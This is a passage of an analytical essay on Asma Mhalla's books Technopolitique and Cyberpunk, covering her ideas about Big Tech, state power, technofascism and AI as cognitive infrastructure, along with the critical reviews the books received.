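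Altman's tour is a mild example, because company heads have long lobbied governments. Musk's Starlink satellites illustrate her point better, since commercial suppliers don't normally decide where their customers may fight. The Ukrainian army came to rely on the satellites after the Russian invasion in 2022, and that year Musk refused to extend the service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

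BigState is Mhalla's name for a state that works closely with these companies and, above all, makes massive use of technology to exercise power. She considers the American and Chinese models very similar in this respect. As an example of the cooperation, she cited Britain, where she said projects with Microsoft had almost become national programmes. She thinks the danger for a democracy is the temptation of cheap mass surveillance. In her view, Russia, China and, in some respects, India push such surveillance to the limit, while France still has safeguards.

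By this definition almost every rich country is at least partly a BigState, since most governments buy cloud services from American companies and use software to look for crime or fraud, so the concept would be more useful with a threshold. Treating the United States and China as similar also hides a difference that matters for surveillance, because an American company can sue its government and win, which a Chinese company can hardly hope to do.

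Seuil describes the two powers together as a new "Leviathan with two heads". The image comes from the 17th-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, whose Leviathan was a state to which people give up power in return for protection. Hobbes insisted that sovereignty could not be divided, so he would have expected a Leviathan with two heads to lead to civil war. In Mhalla's version, the companies strengthen the United States against China but also disturb its democracy.

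The two heads were easy to see in 2025, when Musk led a cost-cutting drive inside the Trump administration while his companies held large government contracts. When he and Trump fell out that June, Trump threatened to cancel the contracts, and Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts. Neither carried out his threat, presumably because each needed the other.

Mhalla would object to the arrangement even if the two heads never came into conflict. In her interview with Souveraine Tech, she defined sovereignty as a people's ability to decide its own future under agreed rules, such as representative democracy and the rule of law, rather than as supreme power. Voters cannot replace the owner of a satellite network as they can a president.

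Irénée Régnauld, a French researcher and essayist on technology, reviewed *Technopolitique* in May 2024 for the online magazine LVSL. According to Wikipedia's article on Mhalla, he objected that she is reluctant to name the people, companies and governments responsible, which leaves an overly general contrast between "us" and "them". His blog, Mais où va le web, lists the review under a title that describes her idea of democracy as "us against them".

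Régnauld's objection is too strong if it means that Mhalla names nobody, but it is fair to the way she explains causes. The book has a long section on the "Musk system", which covers Musk's trolling as a business method and his disregard for the normal ranking of laws and rules. But she defines "Total Technology", one of her central terms, as the idea that technology carries a total political project because of its will to unlimited power and control. Technology has no will, and a reader cannot tell from the definition whose will it is or whom to hold to account.

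Régnauld has since written about the kind of actors he would like critics to name. In *La sommation technologique* (2026), he does not mention Mhalla in the introduction, but he warns that focusing on American abuses makes the problem seem to come from elsewhere. In France, he finds venture capitalists and heads of private investment funds who support both the technology industry and a reactionary social order. He also writes that the French police already use facial recognition illegally. If he is right, Mhalla was too generous about French safeguards.

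### Everyone a soldier

Lawyers call a product "dual-use" when it has both civilian and military uses, and governments control its export for that reason. Mhalla stretches the idea, calling new technologies dual because they also join the public and private spheres, and the individual and society. Her military examples are the drones in Ukraine and the software that Israel uses to select targets in Gaza, though she doubts that the resulting strikes are "surgical".

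From this she argues that technology makes everyone a soldier, because of two features of what she calls the technological shock, micro-targeting and "hyperspeed". Advertisers and governments used to study broad groups of people, but personal data now lets them examine a single person almost as an entomologist examines an insect. Hyperspeed, for which she draws on the French theorist of speed Paul Virilio, leaves people too little time to check what they see. Her example is the influencer who starts with a small, playful following, quickly gains a larger one and ends up serving less open aims.

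A person with a phone can therefore be both the target of a campaign and the means of spreading it, as Mhalla told the deputies in 2022. This is what Seuil means when it says that people become soldiers whether they like it or not and that their brains become the "ultimate battlefield". James Giordano, an American neuroscientist, had already used the image in 2018, when he told cadets at West Point that the brain was the battlefield of the future.

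Taken literally, the claim that citizens are soldiers is false. A soldier belongs to an army, follows orders and may lawfully be killed by the enemy. Someone who unknowingly passes on a false story is more like a civilian whose house an army has occupied. The difference matters because a government that sees its citizens as combatants has a reason to police what they say. Mhalla is aware of this risk. In one heading she calls information a matter of national security, but in others she sets "cognitive freedom" beside "cognitive security" and asks whether security through technology is an eternal dilemma for democracies. She uses military language even for her solutions, such as the "citizen-soldier" and a "human iron dome". The second term alludes to Israel's missile defence system and seems to mean a population that can intercept manipulation before it does harm.

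### The argument of *Technopolitique*

Put in order, the argument of the book is roughly this:

1. Digital technologies now work very fast and reach people individually through their personal data.
2. The same technologies serve civilian and military purposes.
3. A few companies control them, and have become political actors as a result.
4. States need these companies to be powerful abroad, and use their tools to govern at home.
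5. Companies and states therefore share powers that once belonged to the state, and ordinary users are drawn into conflicts between states.
6. Existing democratic institutions were not built for this, so democracies need new ones.

The first four points are fairly easy to defend, at least for the United States. The fifth is harder, because a company can be indispensable without governing. The US Congress passed a law in 2024 to force the sale of TikTok's American business, which suggests that states can still overrule companies when they choose to. Mhalla partly anticipates this objection in a chapter where she distinguishes *puissance*, the capacity to do things, from *pouvoir*, authority over others. She notes in the chapter's title that one is not always the other.

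She answers the last point with "co-governance" based on a wider, shared sovereignty. She also proposes new rights and considers whether Big Tech should be treated as public infrastructure. The weakness of co-governance is that, if it includes the companies, it gives a formal role to the unelected actors whose influence worries her.

Dominique Boullier, a sociologist known for his work on social networks, reviewed the book on 17 April 2024 in AOC, a French online daily of ideas. According to Wikipedia, he found that it contained too little investigation, was inconsistent on economics, technology and international affairs, and was full of undefined terms built on "hyper", "big" and "meta".

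His complaint about style is easy to confirm. The table of contents alone has hyperspeed, hyperpower, hyper-personalisation and hyperwar. Mhalla does define some of her terms, and she gives hyperwar its own section, but her definitions do not always settle the meaning. For example, she uses "symbiosis" for both a danger and part of the solution. She defines it as an organic fusion of things that survive and evolve together, and calls it more radical and more dangerous than a simple overlap. Yet in the last chapter, "symbiotic democracy" is the principle on which she wants to build a new political society.

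Whether the charge of thin investigation is fair depends on what Boullier expected. The book has about 12 pages of bibliographical notes, according to the defence ministry library's catalogue, so Mhalla did work from sources. Notes are not the same as fieldwork, such as interviews with engineers or officials, but she had presented the book as a subjective vision and accepted the risk of being wrong. That framing is a reasonable answer to a reader who wanted fieldwork, but not to one who wanted clearer terms, because an essay depends on its concepts even more than an empirical study does. She does not appear to have replied publicly to either Boullier or Régnauld.

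### AI and the people who use it

The chapter on AI in *Technopolitique* begins with a section about how AI is already here and the world has not collapsed. Mhalla writes in the introduction that she wants to calm irrational fears and "prefabricated panic". She treats AI mainly as a subject of ideological struggle within Silicon Valley and asks whether this is an "Oppenheimer moment", after the physicist who led the making of the atomic bomb.

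Mhalla sees the danger in what people do with AI. She told Politique Internationale that AI could quickly come to shape politics if someone used it to silence opinion, spread false information or make wars more lethal. She has said much less about whether humans could lose control of AI. She comes closest in a section of *Technopolitique* on the "military singularity", a term that usually means the point at which combat becomes too fast for human commanders. She took no position on human extinction in her 2026 newsletter essay.

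Her emphasis on misuse suits a political scientist, and her examples from Ukraine and Gaza are real, but that emphasis leaves out accidents. A targeting system can kill the wrong people without anyone intending it, and a rule against malicious use would not prevent that.

Mhalla thinks lawmakers and the public should share the job of governing AI. She thinks Europe started very late and relied too long on declarations of principle. She welcomes the newer EU rules but finds regulation too "siloed", with separate laws for connected problems. She is sceptical about rationing screen time, which she considers technically difficult. She prefers what she calls "cognitive hygiene", which means waiting a few seconds before reacting to something online and asking whether it is valid, where it comes from and what its author wants. The advice is sensible, but a few seconds are rarely enough to detect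 a good forgery. Mhalla also concedes that social inequality leaves some young people more exposed than others.

### What *Cyberpunk* changes

Mhalla published *Cyberpunk* eight months after Donald Trump returned to the White House. It is narrower and darker than her first book, which dealt with how companies and states share power. In *Cyberpunk*, Mhalla also considers what kind of regime they are creating, and she concentrates on the United States. The title refers to a branch of science fiction, best known from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), in which giant corporations and the state merge. Mhalla thinks the real world has come to resemble it. Erika Pirić (2025), of EHESS, where Mhalla took her doctorate, reviewed the book in detail for the journal of the Croatian Political Science Association.

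Mhalla does find parallels with historical fascism, as Pirić reports. She compares Project 2025, a conservative think tank's plan for Trump's second term, with the fusion of party and state under fascism. She also compares Silicon Valley's love of speed and machines with that of the Italian futurists, and the resentment caused by globalisation with the humiliation of defeated soldiers after the First World War. But she calls the result a "simulacrum", the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard's term for a copy without an original. In her account, Trump turns the symbols and rhetoric of fascism into a media show, while the real change takes place in the technology.

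Seven Stories Press presents the book as describing a new, technologically mediated regime rather than fascism's return. Western democracies could drift into such a regime without any formal break, so there might be no coup to resist. Citéphilo raised the same possibility in *Cyberpunk. le nouveau système totalitaire*, its announcement of a talk she gave on 1 November 2025, by asking whether technofascism had arrived or we were already at the next stage.

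Christian Sautter, a former French finance minister, and Catherine Cadou, a translator, reviewed Mhalla's book favourably in *Cyberpunk et si beau livre* (2025), calling it "annoying but indispensable". It annoyed them because its short, crackling sentences imitate the political spectacle it condemns. They also complained that she overuses violent words such as "fascism". They found the book indispensable because Mhalla had read George Orwell and Hannah Arendt well.

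Her picture of the state has also changed. *Technopolitique* has a section on the return of strong states. The French summary of *Cyberpunk*, which the Bibliothèques numériques de la Défense reproduce, describes a state that withdraws in order to control everything better. The two descriptions may be compatible. In 2025 the Trump administration cut many federal agencies while it expanded immigration enforcement, and according to Pirić, Mhalla thinks such contradictions make the new regime flexible. But the change in her picture means that "BigState" no longer clearly refers to a bigger state.

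AI has a larger role in Mhalla's second book, *Cyberpunk*, than in *Technopolitique*, where it is chiefly a tool that people can misuse. In *Cyberpunk*, she treats AI systems as "cognitive infrastructure" that sets the limits of what people can think, much as a road network limits where they can easily drive. For example, someone who gets a single answer from a chatbot, rather than a list of pages from a search engine, may never learn that other answers existed.

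Mhalla describes a system in which a constant flood of information wears people out until they obey willingly. She contrasts it with Chinese-style surveillance, which watches what people do. Sautter and Cadou identify "saturation" as the key word and quote her remark that thinking used to mean doubting and criticising but now means clicking.

Mhalla's claim that AI systems narrow what people can think is the most interesting in the book and also the least well supported. If it were true, researchers should be able to find opinions becoming more alike among heavy users. Pirić judged her account suggestive but not always verified, and closer to a philosophical essay on the spirit of the age than to an empirical study. Mhalla also describes a system that can absorb any resistance and turn it into a product. It is hard to say what would count against this claim, since even a bestselling book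 against the system would be evidence for it.

Pirić mainly criticized Mhalla's concepts. She found "totalitarianism" more of a metaphor than an analytical term, because Mhalla never clearly connects Arendt's theory to today's technology. She also saw no criterion for distinguishing postmodern fascism, hypermodern fascism and neofascism, and thought Mhalla had merged several distinct movements. One of them is neoreaction, an antidemocratic current that began online. Its best-known writer, Curtis Yarvin, wants a chief executive to run the state like a company.

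Durand Folco (2026) is more precise in *Les racines idéologiques du technofascisme*, where he separates two ideologies within the coalition around Trump. The populist wing favours tariffs, isolationism and traditional values, while the Silicon Valley wing draws on Yarvin and wants rule by a technological elite. This distinction helps explain why the two might quarrel, as Trump and Musk did. Like Mhalla, Durand Folco did no fieldwork for his analysis. He cites *Cyberpunk* at the outset as one of the recent academic works that deepened the concept of technofascism. This suggests that some scholars take the book seriously, but he mentions it only in passing and does not assess its argument.

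Two of Pirić's other objections resemble Régnauld's, although she was reviewing a different book. She thought Mhalla's loaded vocabulary encouraged a black-and-white view of "us" against "them". She also found the book too centred on the United States, since European institutions and history differ enough to need their own analysis. Still, she praised its wide theoretical range and recommended it as a valuable introduction. Mhalla does not seem to have answered this review either.

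*Cyberpunk* ends more hopefully. Mhalla calls on people, Europeans in particular, to wean themselves off their screens, slow down and meet in person in cafés, assemblies and popular universities. Pirić adds that she sees journalism, the courts and universities as democracy's first line of defence. These proposals are more collective than cognitive hygiene, but they don't give anyone a say in how a company designs its platform or trains its AI. Mhalla had at least tried to do that in *Technopolitique*, where she proposed new rights and raised the question of public infrastructure.
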